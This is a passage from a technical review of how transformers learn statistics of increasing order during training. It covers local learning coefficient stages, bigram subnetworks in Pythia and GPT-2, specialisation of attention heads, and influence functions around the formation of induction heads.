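Hoogland and colleagues also trained a transformer with about 52,000 weights on linear regression. Each sequence contains up to eight examples, and each example pairs a list of four numbers with an output. The output is a weighted sum of the four numbers plus noise. The weighting changes from sequence to sequence, so the model has to infer it from the earlier examples. Plateaus in the LLC again divided the training run, this time 500,000 steps long, into five stages.

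In LR1 (up to step 1,000), the model learned to predict values close to zero whatever the examples showed. The weightings average to zero over all sequences, so zero is the best prediction for a model that ignores the context. Similarly, in the bigram stage, the language model made the best prediction from the current token alone. In LR2 (steps 1,000 to 40,000), the model learned to use the earlier examples, and the LLC kept rising.

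In LR3 (steps 40,000 to 126,000) and LR4 (steps 126,000 to 320,000), the LLC fell. The model continued to improve on typical sequences but got worse on inputs much larger than usual. At the same time, many of the weights that rescale its internal activations shrank to zero. Once such a weight is zero, some of the weights after it no longer affect the output. Each unused weight can lower the LLC, so this may explain part of the fall. The researchers again found no significant change in LR5.

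The regression model also let them check whether ordinary curvature would have found the same stages. Two common measures calculated from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, missed three of the four boundaries. From about step 20,000, curvature fell while the LLC was still rising. The LLC estimate therefore contains information that these measures lack, even though the pull in the sampling method makes it somewhat sensitive to curvature.

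The stages in which the LLC falls don't fit the usual free-energy explanation, in which the learner moves to a solution with a lower loss but a higher LLC. Moving to an equally accurate solution with a lower LLC would also reduce the free energy, but an ideal Bayesian learner would have preferred that solution from the start. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the difference between Bayesian learning and gradient descent may be responsible, but leave a full explanation open. The LLC also falls during the language model's LM3 stage.

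### Other runs and larger models

To see whether the stages were specific to one run, Hoogland and colleagues trained each model with five random seeds, which changed the initial weights and the order of the data. All five runs of the language model went through LM1 to LM4. In three of them, the procedure split LM5 in two. All the regression runs had the same five stages, with very little variation.

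These checks make chance an unlikely explanation for the early boundaries, but they cover only one architecture and dataset for each task. Hoogland and colleagues call their models "case studies" and don't claim that the stages are universal, since transformers with other architectures, data or training settings may develop differently. They also expect only large changes, such as the start of in-context learning, to produce separate plateaus. A version of the LLC for individual attention heads, used in later work, can pick up more detail.

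An earlier version of the paper was titled *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. The current title, also used for the 2025 journal version, omits "drives". This matches the evidence, since the experiments show that changes in the LLC and in the model roughly coincide, but not that one causes the other. The abstract calls the findings "suggestive evidence" of a link.

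Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) later applied the method to much larger models, though for a different purpose. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, they estimated the LLC of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters at checkpoints throughout training. They compared these estimates with how far they could compress each model before its loss rose by more than a fixed amount. Models with higher LLCs tended to be harder to compress. For quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, the relationship was close to linear over much of training.

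This is useful because nobody knows the true LLC of a large transformer, so the estimates can't be checked against it. Compressibility provides an independent check, and it suggests that the estimates still reflect a real property of the model at this scale. It doesn't show whether Pythia's LLC curve has plateaus like the small model's, or whether they would coincide with the n-gram peaks in Pythia's predictions.

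Predicting a change before it happens would be a stronger test of the method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, notes that researchers have mostly matched changes in the LLC to known events after training was over, and that nobody has yet used it to predict a transition.

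## Which parts of a transformer carry each statistic

The LLC curves in the previous section describe a whole network. To connect training stages with particular statistics, we also need to know which components compute those statistics, and what happens to those components when the network later learns something more complicated.

### What each depth allows

A transformer uses its embedding matrix to turn each token into a vector. The layers add to this vector through attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector into a score for every possible next token.

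*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al., 2021) works out what transformers without MLPs can compute at different depths. With no layers, the next-token scores depend only on the current token, so the network can do no better than predict from bigrams. Its embedding and unembedding matrices work as a compressed bigram table. With a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens and vectors of 256 numbers, the two matrices hold 2.56 million numbers, while the full table has 25 million entries.

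One attention layer adds skip-trigrams, such as "keep … in" followed by "mind". How strongly a head attends from "in" back to "keep" depends on both tokens, and what it then adds to the score of "mind" depends on "keep". Because no single number in the head depends on all three tokens, a head that raises "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at" must also raise "bay" after "keep … in", and other parts of the network have to correct the error. In Rende and colleagues' factored attention, the attention strength depends only on the positions, so a single layer can't go beyond pairs.

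In a two-layer transformer, a head in the second layer can use the first layer's output, which makes induction heads possible. Olsson and colleagues showed in 2022 that two-layer transformers without MLPs develop them. This fits the Markov experiments, in which one-layer transformers never did noticeably better than in-context unigram counts.

The small two-layer language model of Hoogland and colleagues seems to go through these depths in sequence. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) compared it with trained zero-layer and one-layer networks. It first behaved like the zero-layer network, then like the one-layer network, and began to differ from the one-layer network around stage LM3.

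Depth limits what a network can represent, but it doesn't explain why training follows this sequence, because gradient descent can change every layer from the first step. Attention can't explain it either, since Michaelov and colleagues found the same sequence of n-gram peaks in Mamba and RWKV models. The depth limits are also looser in ordinary transformers. One layer is enough for general trigrams, because a head can copy the previous token to the current position and an MLP can then respond to the pair.

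### A small subnetwork for bigrams

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched trained Pythia and GPT-2 models for small sets of weights that make bigram predictions without the rest of the network. They kept every weight at its trained value and multiplied it by a mask value between 0 and 1. They trained the masks to make the network's output match the bigram frequencies, with a penalty that favoured masks near 0. As training went on, they pushed the masks towards exactly 0 or 1, so that each weight was finally either kept or removed. They always kept the embedding and unembedding matrices.

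In all eight models, the surprisals of the best subnetwork had a correlation above 0.95 with those of a bigram model, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for the full networks. The correlation levelled off once the subnetwork had about 10 million weights, whatever the size of the model. Much smaller subnetworks came close to that level. In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork of about 1.4 million weights, or 0.17% of those outside the embeddings, reached a correlation of 0.959.

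The first layer's MLP contained more of these weights than any other component. By the end of Pythia 1B's training, 82% of the subnetwork was in MLPs and 18% in attention layers, which makes sense because a bigram prediction doesn't need information from earlier tokens.

To examine what the first layer does, Chang and Bergen also fitted one linear map from each layer's vectors back to the embeddings and another to the final vectors, and measured how far each map rotates the vectors. In GPT-2 large, the first layer increases the median rotation back to the embeddings from 0 to 56 degrees and reduces the rotation to the final vectors from 71 to 46 degrees. Much of the conversion from a representation of the current token to a prediction of the next one therefore happens in the first layer. The bigram subnetworks produce a similar change, while random subnetworks of the same size produce a much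 smaller one.

The zero-layer picture of bigrams stored in the embeddings doesn't carry over to these larger models:

| What the network consists of | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1B | GPT-2 small (retrained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trained network | 0.690 | 0.632 | 0.680 |
| Bigram subnetwork | 0.964 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Trained embedding and unembedding only | 0.305 | 0.628 | 0.680 |
| The same two matrices, joined by a fitted linear map | 0.615 | 0.936 | 0.921 |
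| Subnetwork of random layers, with trained embedding and unembedding | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.974 |
| Subnetwork of a completely random network | 0.787 | 0.896 | 0.759 |

The values are correlations with bigram surprisals. The two matrices alone give low correlations, but adding a single linear map between them raises the correlation above 0.9 in two of the three models. Much of the bigram information is therefore in the matrices, and the layers convert it into a usable form.

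The fifth row shows a limitation of the method, which finds a good bigram subnetwork even in layers that have learned nothing. Choosing which of tens or hundreds of millions of weights to keep is itself a powerful way to fit the bigram frequencies. This comparison didn't penalize subnetwork size, and masks trained without that penalty typically keep about half the weights, so the result may not apply to the very small subnetworks. The location is also partly independent of training, since the first MLP already had the largest share of the subnetwork in a random network.

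Removing the subnetwork gives better evidence that the trained network uses these weights. When Chang and Bergen set them to zero, the loss rose sharply and the model repeated a single frequent token. Removing equally many random weights from the same components had almost no effect. They also trained masks to preserve the full model's predictions with as few weights as possible. Removing one of these "optimal" subnetworks, which was slightly larger than the bigram subnetwork, did about as much damage. In Pythia 1B, the optimal subnetwork contained 38% of the bigram subnetwork's weights, about 15 times as many as expected by chance.

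The random comparison matched the number of weights in each component but not their magnitudes, so part of the damage might come from removing unusually large weights. The damage was also much more general than a loss of bigram predictions, which should have left the network able to use longer contexts. Later layers probably need the first layer's output for most of what they do. Chang and Bergen don't claim that the full network makes a bigram prediction in an early layer and then refines it, because existing methods for detecting such intermediate predictions either miss too many or find too many.

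### How attention heads differentiate

In a network without MLPs, attention heads have to store most patterns longer than a bigram. Wang and colleagues studied the 16 heads of the small language model by estimating a separate LLC for each. They used the same random walk as before, but let only one head's weights change at a time. We can think of a head's LLC as the number of extra bits needed to specify its weights each time the permitted loss halves. For the loss w², halving the permitted loss narrows the valley by a factor of √2, so specifying w takes half a bit more, which matches the LLC of 1/2.

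To find out what each head does, researchers replaced its output with its average value and recorded which tokens became hardest to predict. Two heads mainly attend to the previous token, one attends to the current token, and two are induction heads. The other 11 mostly help to predict multigrams, which are common token patterns that may have gaps. Some of these heads have a recognisable speciality, such as closing brackets and quotation marks or completing phrases like "prevent … from".

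The LLC curves of all the heads were similar early in training and then separated. Wang and colleagues used an algorithm to group the curves by shape, and the groups matched the types they had found by disabling heads. In the second layer, the heads with the highest LLCs had memorised the most multigrams, while the induction heads and the bracket head had lower values. A long list of phrases takes more information to store than one rule that works for any token. A head's LLC therefore measures how much the head stores, which is different from the order of the statistics it uses.

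The LLC can also be calculated using the loss on a chosen kind of data. On computer code, which contains many repeated names, the induction heads had higher LLCs than on ordinary text, and the multigram heads had lower ones. The two induction heads had nearly the same LLC on ordinary text but quite different ones on code, which suggested that one of them specialises in code. Consistent with this, disabling that head mostly harmed predictions involving punctuation and special characters. It also developed several thousand steps after the other. Two heads that use the same kind of in-context statistic can therefore form at different times, depending on which text they help predict.

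As with the LLC of the whole model, nobody knows the true values. Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of the heads more than the numbers.

### Which heads support which tokens

*Embryology of a Language Model* uses a related measure, susceptibility, to connect each head with individual tokens in their context. Susceptibility is minus the covariance, over many small random changes to the head's weights, between the change in overall loss and the change in the token's loss relative to the average. It is negative if changes that raise the overall loss tend to raise the token's loss even more, which suggests that the head helps to predict the token. It is positive if such changes tend to improve the token's prediction relative to others, which suggests that the head suppresses it.

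Susceptibility also approximates, up to a constant factor, how quickly the head's LLC would change if that token became slightly more common in that context.

Each token has 16 susceptibilities, one for each head. The researchers mapped 260,000 tokens with UMAP, a method that here places tokens with similar susceptibilities near each other. They coloured the points by type, such as word beginnings, word endings, spaces, numbers and repeated token pairs.

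| Step | End of stage | Arrangement of the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | LM1 | Most types overlap |
| 9,000 | LM3 | Some spaces form a separate cluster, but the main body is still mixed |
| 17,500 | LM4 | Types form bands, with repeated pairs on the opposite side from word endings |
| 49,900 | LM5 | The bands remain, and spaces that follow many other spaces extend outwards as a "fin" |

At step 900, a single direction explained 98.8% of the variation in susceptibilities, so the heads hardly differed in which tokens they supported. We would expect this from a model that still relies mainly on bigrams, which don't require attention.

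The change during LM4 comes from the induction circuit. A repeated pair counted only if its second token had at most a 5% probability of following the first in the corpus, so stored bigrams can't explain the result. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the share of these tokens' variation along the second main direction rose from 2.3% to 6.4%.

The fin was a new discovery. It suggests that the model has some way of counting spaces, possibly spread over many heads, but nobody has worked out how it works. All four training runs developed a fin, but in two of them it formed without the early separate cluster, so a network can reach a similar final arrangement in different ways. The fin depends on a tokenizer that produces many individual spaces.

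The maps group tokens by type, not by the order of the statistics needed to predict them. Predicting a word ending, for example, might take a bigram or a 4-gram. The maps therefore show when the heads start to treat different tokens differently, but they can't show whether a head moves from second-order to third-order statistics. They also leave out the embeddings, where this model can store bigrams.

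### Reading n-gram probabilities from activations

Probes are a more direct way to look for an order, as long as pointwise mutual information (PMI) is used to separate out the lower-order part of each n-gram probability. The log-probability of token c after tokens a and b splits exactly into three parts:

log p(c | a, b) = log p(c) + PMI(c; b) + PMI(c; a | b)

The first part is the token's overall frequency. The second is what the previous token b adds. The third is what a adds once b is known, and it is the only part that needs a trigram.

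A probe could predict the trigram log-probabilities of the two-letter chain from the first section perfectly from a network that has learned only bigram statistics, because the trigram part adds no information in that chain. The log-probability of an A after two other As is the sum of its unigram, bigram and trigram parts, −0.415 + 0.263 + 0 = −0.152. In the XOR chain from the same section, a bit that follows the rule has the same total, −1 + 0 + 0.848 = −0.152, but everything beyond the unigram part comes from the trigram.

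*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* applies this split to two fully trained Pythia models. The table gives R², the share of the variation that the best layer's linear probe explained on n-grams it had not trained on:

| Target | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram log-probability | 0.890 | 0.886 |
| Bigram log-probability | 0.835 | 0.824 |
| Bigram PMI | 0.644 | 0.625 |
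| Trigram log-probability | 0.758 | 0.764 |
| Trigram PMI | 0.157 | 0.179 |

The probe recovers very little of the information that the first token of a trigram adds. It recovers bigram statistics much better, so the models' vectors contain second-order information.

The models may know more about trigrams than the low probe score suggests. The targets come from unsmoothed counts in WikiText-103, which is much smaller than Pythia's training corpus, so the values for rare trigrams contain noise that no probe can predict. A linear probe also misses information that the network stores in a nonlinear form. Even when a probe scores high, the network may not use the information that the probe reads.

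### What happens to the early components

The low-order information mostly persists. Chang and Bergen trained new masks at 16 checkpoints of Pythia 1B. The resulting subnetworks matched bigrams best at around step 4,000, over 2,000 steps after the full network's predictions did. The network apparently continued to learn bigrams after its predictions had started to move away from them.

After step 4,000, the bigram information became less compact. A subnetwork of 500,000 weights reached an estimated correlation of 0.949 at step 4,000 but only 0.919 at the end of training. The subnetworks also spread into more layers and into attention. Chang and Bergen suggest that the network partly reuses the original weights for more detailed predictions. They trained a new mask for each checkpoint, so we can't tell whether the same weights carried the bigram information throughout.

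Unigram information also remains in the network after the unigram phase ends. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* reports that the outputs of the two Pythia models were closest to the unigram distribution at steps 128 and 256, but probes could still read unigram log-probabilities well at the end of training. It also measures how strongly the loss responds to changes along the probe's direction. In an early layer of Pythia 1B, this sensitivity peaked early, fell, and then rose again to a high level. The loss therefore still depends on that direction late in training, although this doesn't prove that the network uses it to represent word frequency.

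Individual attention heads are less stable. To track simple patterns, Wang and colleagues estimated each head's LLC on data generated by a one-layer transformer, which can't produce patterns that need two layers. From around stage LM3, these values fell relative to the LLCs on ordinary text. The first layer's multigram heads had some of the largest falls, which suggests they were losing simple patterns.

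Disabling heads at different checkpoints showed that some of the patterns moved between heads during training. At step 8,500, one head in the first layer helped to predict "ago" in phrases such as "years ago". By the end of training, a head in the second layer did this instead, and the original head helped with "ago" only as the end of a word, as in "Santiago". Another first-layer head initially completed words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions" and later helped to match brackets. The two previous-token heads, which the induction circuit needs, also began as n-gram heads.

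The second-layer bracket head shows what the network gains from this reorganisation. Replacing its input from the first layer's multigram heads with an average raised the loss on artificial sentences with nested brackets, but only after those heads had changed roles. By the end of training, the same replacement had little effect on brackets that weren't nested. Wang and colleagues conclude that the first-layer heads stop storing some simple patterns and instead supply information for more complicated ones.

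This is good evidence that heads change roles, but weaker evidence that they overwrite the patterns they stored. The researchers examined only the 1,000 tokens that each head affected most, so a pattern can drop off the list while the head still stores it. At least some of the patterns moved to other heads, so the network kept them. The clearest sign of forgetting is that the smaller Pythia models' loss on text generated from n-grams rose again late in training.

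Low-order statistics therefore seem to survive as the network learns higher-order ones, while the components that carry them spread out, change roles or lose patterns to other components. The evidence for persistence comes from models with up to a billion weights, but the evidence for heads changing roles comes from one very small architecture without MLPs. It is also unclear whether the later components could have formed without the earlier ones, because Chang and Bergen's removal experiments used fully trained models, which had already adapted to having a bigram subnetwork. A better test would be to remove the subnetwork early in training and see what the network learns next.

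## Tracing stage changes to training examples

We can know when an induction head formed without knowing which training text made it form. To find out, researchers measure influence, which is how much the model's loss on one example changes when another example is given more weight in training. By measuring it at successive checkpoints, they can see whether different data matter before, during and after a stage boundary.

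### Influence at a minimum of the loss

The classical influence function assumes that the network has reached a minimum of its total training loss. Giving example i slightly more weight moves that minimum, which changes the loss on example j at a rate of

−∇ℓⱼ · H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ.

Here ∇ℓᵢ and ∇ℓⱼ are the gradients of the losses on i and j, and H is the Hessian of the total loss. A negative influence means more weight on i lowers the loss on j, so i is helpful for j.

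For example, suppose a network has a single weight w and three training examples, with losses ½w², ½(w − 1)² and ½(w − 5)². The total loss is lowest at w = 2, where its second derivative is 3 and the three gradients are 2, 1 and −3. The influence of the first example on the second is −(1 × 2)/3 = −0.67, and its influence on the third is −(−3 × 2)/3 = +2. More weight on the first example moves w towards 0, closer to 1 and further from 5.

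The formula fails at degenerate points, where the curvature is zero in at least one direction, so H has no inverse. The usual remedy, damping, adds a small constant to the curvature in every direction, but the result then depends on the constant. In a flat direction, the inverse is 10 with a constant of 0.1 and 100 with 0.01. The formula also assumes that the network is at a minimum, which usually isn't true in the middle of training.

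The classical formula also doesn't account for when the network saw an example, so two identical examples always have the same influence. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) instead estimates how the final model would differ if training had skipped an example at one particular step. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1% of the Pile, average influence was high very briefly at the start, stayed low for a long time, and then gradually rose. This measure only captures effects on the final loss, so an example that mattered at an early stage boundary can get a low score if the network later learned the same thing from other examples.

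### Influence as a covariance

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu et al., 2025) avoids inverting the Hessian by replacing the single minimum with a probability distribution over weights near a checkpoint. The probability of each setting of the weights is proportional to exp(−(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + …)), which is larger when the total loss is lower, multiplied by a factor that decreases with distance from the checkpoint.

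Giving example i a little more weight, ε, multiplies the probability of each setting of the weights by exp(−εℓᵢ), which is about 1 − εℓᵢ. After rescaling so that the probabilities again add up to one, the average of ℓⱼ has changed by

−ε(E[ℓᵢℓⱼ] − E[ℓᵢ]E[ℓⱼ]).

The Bayesian influence function is therefore −Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ). If the losses on two examples tend to rise and fall together as the network's parameters vary, giving one example more weight lowers the expected loss on the other.

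In the one-weight network (without the pull), the distribution is a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 1/3. The two Bayesian influences are −0.72 and +1.94, close to the classical values of −0.67 and +2, and the difference shrinks as the number of examples grows. Unlike the classical formula, the Bayesian formula also works at degenerate points and at checkpoints that aren't minima.

Researchers estimate the covariance by taking the same kind of random walk as for the LLC and recording the loss on every example at each step. A language model's loss is a sum over tokens, so the same walk also gives the influence of each token on every other. Researchers often divide the covariance by the standard deviations of the two losses to get a correlation. The correlation is more stable, but it can change because either loss varies more or less on its own.

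Kreer and colleagues checked the method by retraining an image classifier on random subsets of CIFAR-10. The method predicted the resulting losses about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation to the classical formula. It did worse than EK-FAC when they fine-tuned the smallest Pythia model, which has 14 million parameters. They attribute this to the difficulty of sampling the weights of language models, a problem that also affects the experiments below.

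### An extra term near a transition

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, used singular learning theory to predict how influence should change at a stage boundary. By the free-energy argument, a Bayesian learner can switch from one region of weights, U, to another, V, as data accumulate. Near the switch, both regions have substantial probability, π_U and π_V. The covariance of two losses then has two parts:

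Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ) = average covariance within the regions + π_U π_V (μᵢ,U − μᵢ,V)(μⱼ,U − μⱼ,V),

where μᵢ,U is the average loss on example i in region U, and so on. The last part is the between-phase term. It is zero when one region has all the probability.

Suppose moving from U to V lowers the average loss on example i from 3 to 1 but raises the average loss on example j from 1 to 2. The differences in the formula are then 2 and −1. If the two regions are equally probable, the between-phase term is 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 × (−1) = −0.5, which contributes +0.5 to the influence. Giving i more weight makes V more probable, which raises the expected loss on j.

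If the influence within each region is −0.2, so that i normally helps j, the total changes as follows:

| Probability of V | Between-phase contribution to influence | Total influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +0.02 | −0.18 |
| 0.10 | +0.18 | −0.02 |
| 0.50 | +0.50 | +0.30 |
| 0.90 | +0.18 | −0.02 |
| 0.99 | +0.02 | −0.18 |

The influence changes sign at the transition and then changes back. The change of sign would last only if the influence within region V differed from the influence within region U. The peak in influence is largest for examples on which the two regions differ most, so those examples should show what changes at the transition.

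The peak can also be narrow. In the earlier free-energy example, one solution overtakes another at about 9,100 samples. Both have a probability of at least 10% only within about 250 samples of that point, so widely spaced checkpoints could easily miss the peak.

A more basic problem is that the random walk can measure the between-phase term only if it visits both regions, and researchers set the pull towards the checkpoint partly to keep it from doing so. So even if influence peaks at a boundary, the peak may come from changes within a single region. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that the link between Bayesian learning and SGD remains a gap in the theory.

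### Animals and plants

To test the prediction, Lee and colleagues trained a small network on eight living things, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. The network had to output 15 features for each, such as whether it is an animal or whether it is a bird. It had two layers and no activation function, and theorists already knew that such networks learn broad categories before narrower ones. This one first learned to distinguish animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats.

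The researchers measured how the dog example influenced the others throughout training. At first, more weight on the dog lowered the loss on the sparrow, because both are animals. When the network began to distinguish mammals from birds, more weight on the dog raised the loss on the sparrow. A possible explanation is that a network that can't yet tell the two groups apart predicts something like an average animal for both. More weight on the dog moves this average towards mammals and away from the sparrow.

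The dog's influence on the cat changed sign in the same way, but later, when the network began to distinguish the two. In each case, the harmful influence peaked when the network's representations of the two examples began to separate.

Lee and colleagues also derived the influence from the network's training dynamics, without assuming a Bayesian learner. The network represents each distinction with a strength g, which grows along an S-shaped curve to a final value s set by the data. g grows sooner when s is larger. Suppose g starts at 0.001 and giving an example more weight raises s from 1 to 1.01. When g would have been 0.5, it is 0.52. Much earlier, when g would have been 0.007, the extra weight hardly changes it, and by the end of training the distinction contributes almost nothing to the loss either way. The example therefore has the most influence while the network is learning the distinction.

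This derivation accounts for the peaks without a between-phase term. The experiment supports the prediction that influence peaks and changes sign at transitions, but it doesn't show that competition between two regions causes these peaks and sign changes.

The stages in this network don't correspond to different orders of statistics either. A linear network's loss depends only on the data's second-order moments, in this case those linking the inputs to the features. All three distinctions are therefore second-order, and the network learns them at different times because some have stronger signals than others. This means a peak in influence can mark a new stage even when the network is still learning statistics of the same order.

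### Removing an example for a short time

As a check, Lee and colleagues retrained the network without the dog and compared its loss on the other examples with the original network's at each point in training. The differences followed the same pattern as the Bayesian estimates and the direct derivation. The published comparison uses the sampling settings that agreed best with retraining, which explains some of the agreement. However, the agreement changed only gradually across settings, and the damped classical formula showed a similar trend.

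Removing the dog for the whole run can't show when it mattered. A difference in loss at epoch 6,000 (an epoch is one pass through the data) could be a delayed effect of the dog's absence much earlier. Lee and colleagues therefore removed the dog for only 100 of the 10,000 epochs, and repeated the experiment with 100-epoch windows starting every 200 epochs. For each window, they added up the difference in loss on another example over the epochs when the dog was absent.

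Removing the dog from the training data harmed the cat most at around epoch 3,000 and helped it most at around epoch 6,000. The measured influence reached its most negative and most positive values at about the same times. For the sparrow, the critical period came earlier, as we would expect given that mammals and birds separate earlier.

This is the strongest evidence that influence measured at a checkpoint reflects what an example does at that point in training. The test is also demanding, because the theory describes very small changes in an example's weight, while removing the dog removes an eighth of the dataset. But the researchers measured the loss only during each window, so we don't know whether the removal delayed the next stage or had any lasting effect.

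### Delimiters and repeated patterns in Pythia

To test on real text, Lee and colleagues estimated influence between tokens at checkpoints of the 14-million-parameter Pythia. They used 600 sequences of 55 tokens and grouped the tokens into six classes: opening delimiters (such as left brackets), closing delimiters, formatting (such as line breaks), parts of words, word endings and induction patterns. A token belongs to an induction pattern if it and the token before it have already occurred as a pair in the passage, like the last B in A B … A B.

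Opening and closing delimiters initially helped each other. Their influence soon changed sign, much as it did for the dog and the sparrow, and Lee and colleagues interpret this as the model learning to distinguish them. But when bracket types were considered individually, opening and closing square, curly and angle brackets each came to help their counterparts as training went on, while parentheses did not. Nobody has matched these changes to stage boundaries found by another method.

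Induction patterns are more clearly connected to a known change. Their influence on one another began to shift at around step 128, became more helpful until about step 30,000, and then weakened. Lee and colleagues note that this agrees with Tigges and colleagues (2024), who found that Pythia's induction circuit starts to form at about the same time and peaks at around step 30,000.

The early part of this match is ambiguous. At step 128, Pythia's loss on text generated from unigram and bigram statistics was approaching its minimum. The induction class includes common pairs such as "of the" whenever they occur twice, and a model can predict those from stored bigram frequencies.

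A further experiment distinguishes better between the two explanations. After step 1,000, Pythia's public checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so Lee and colleagues trained a new copy and saved it every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps. They measured influence between sequences of random tokens in which the second half repeated the first. No two sequences shared any tokens. Stored n-gram frequencies are little help in predicting the second half, which is predictable only because it repeats the first.

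Training on the repeated half of one sequence suddenly began to improve predictions on the repeated halves of others, while influence involving the unrepeated halves hardly changed. The existing scores for identifying induction heads had started to rise slightly earlier, so the timing fits closely.

### Changing the data while induction heads form

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the timing of the data affects when induction heads form. In each run, they trained a three-million-parameter transformer on the Pile for 15,000 steps and multiplied the loss on induction patterns by four during one 500-step window. The window varied between runs, but the initial weights and data order stayed the same.

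| Start of window | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| Step 0 or 1,000 | Later formation, or no stable heads |
| Step 2,000 | Formation at about the usual time |
| Step 4,000 or 5,000 | Faster formation, with a sharp rise during the window |

In the run without extra weight, the influence of induction patterns on each other became much more helpful after about step 2,000. Extra weight sped up the formation of induction heads only once this influence was becoming strongly helpful. The researchers report one run per window, so it's unclear how much the effect would vary across initializations. The extra weight also applied to common repeated pairs, which early in training may have encouraged the model to store bigrams instead of learning to copy from the context, much as learning unigrams delayed learning bigrams in the Markov experiments.

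Two 2026 papers also changed the data to control this transition. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) applied an approximation of the classical formula to the weights of individual attention heads, replacing the usual loss on a test example with a measure of how well the head performs its function. For Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, the study scored every training sequence from the period in which induction heads or previous-token heads form.

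Removing high-influence sequences, at most 10% of the total, made the heads form later, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random sequences had almost no effect. Many of the most influential sequences for induction heads were highly repetitive, such as LaTeX, XML or the string "AczgAczgAczg".

The models eventually reached similar scores with or without these sequences. Induction heads still began to form when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the sequences. The choice of data can therefore change when the boundary occurs, but no small set of examples seems necessary for the heads to form.

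Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, used susceptibilities to choose which tokens to reweight when training a language model with three million parameters. Increasing the weight on tokens associated with the induction circuit made the circuit form sooner, and decreasing it delayed or prevented the circuit's formation. They set the weights before training started, so the experiment shows that these tokens affect the circuit's formation but not when in training they matter most.

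### Influence and n-gram order

None of these experiments isolates n-gram order. The token classes in the Pythia experiment sort tokens by type, so they have the same limitation as the susceptibility maps. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that a readable label for influential data is only a hypothesis, because shared words, the source of a text or its structure can produce the same score.

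The repeated random sequences come closest. They separate a statistic in the context from those the model has stored, and the model can predict the next token by matching just one earlier token. But without a comparison with patterns that require two or three earlier tokens, they can't show a progression from second order to third.

The broadest recent study sorts data by subject and difficulty instead. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, define an example's influence as how far its training update moves the weights towards their final values. Across 18 Pythia runs, each with 154 checkpoints, they found that literature had more influence early in training, while science and technology had more later. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, text that a fully trained model predicted poorly had the most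 influence in the middle of training.

This shift could involve the order of statistics, since subjects differ in how well short n-grams predict their text, but the study doesn't test this explanation. The estimates are also least reliable early on. In a 70-million-parameter model, their correlation with the exact values was 0.62 between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and 0.95 after step 100,000. Pythia most closely resembled unigram and bigram models before step 1,000.

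To test whether learning statistics of increasing order explains the stages, researchers would have to group tokens by how much of their predictability comes from each additional token of context. They could do this by splitting log-probabilities into unigram, bigram and trigram parts. They could then match the groups for word frequency, measure influence within each group at closely spaced checkpoints, and reduce one group's weight for a short window of training. If learning bigrams causes a stage boundary, reducing the bigram group's weight just before that boundary should delay it more than an equal reduction for the trigram group.

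## Whether the statistics being learned explain the stage boundaries

The claim that learning bigrams explains a stage boundary can mean three things, each of which needs more evidence than the one before:

- Coincidence: the boundary falls at the point in training where the network learns the statistic.
- Prediction: we can calculate from the data's statistics at what loss training will pause, or when the boundary will come, without looking at the training run.
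- Intervention: changing the statistic in the data moves or removes the boundary, and similar changes to other statistics don't.

If a stage boundary coincides with the learning of a new statistic, that is weak evidence that one explains the other, because many things change at once early in training. Predicting the boundary from the statistics is stronger evidence. Biderman and colleagues judge progress in the study of training on a similar scale, from predicting a property of a model, to changing it during the run, to designing a procedure that produces it. They warn, though, that a curve fitted to past runs can predict a property even if nobody understands what drives it.

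The table applies the three tests to the boundaries from earlier sections.

| Boundary | Coincides with learning a statistic | Data predict its loss or timing | Changing the data moves or removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov chains, end of the unigram plateau | Yes | Loss, and duration in a simplified model | Yes |
| Artificial four-token interactions, two- and three-body plateaus | Yes | Loss | Only in theory |
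| Tree-structured languages, from one level to the next | Yes, but order and range often grow together | Approximate number of examples | Yes, sparse grammars have no plateau |
| Image classifiers, end of the Gaussian phase | Yes, by definition | Not for real images | Yes, in artificial data |
| Small language model, step 900 | Yes, bigrams | Not tested | Not tested |
| Small language model, step 6,500 | Partly, common 3- and 4-grams | Not tested | Not tested |
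| Small language model, steps 8,500 and 17,000 | No stored statistic, but the induction circuit develops | No | Partly, in other models |
| Regression transformer, step 1,000 | Roughly, the best prediction without context | Not tested | Not tested |
| Regression transformer, later boundaries | No | No | Not tested |

### Where the explanation works

The Markov experiments give the clearest evidence that data statistics explain the stage boundaries. The loss plateaus at a value that researchers can calculate before training, and the long plateau disappears when unigram counts don't help with prediction. In Rende and colleagues' theory, the first layer stays unused on Gaussian data, so the data's statistics can determine whether a component develops as well as when.

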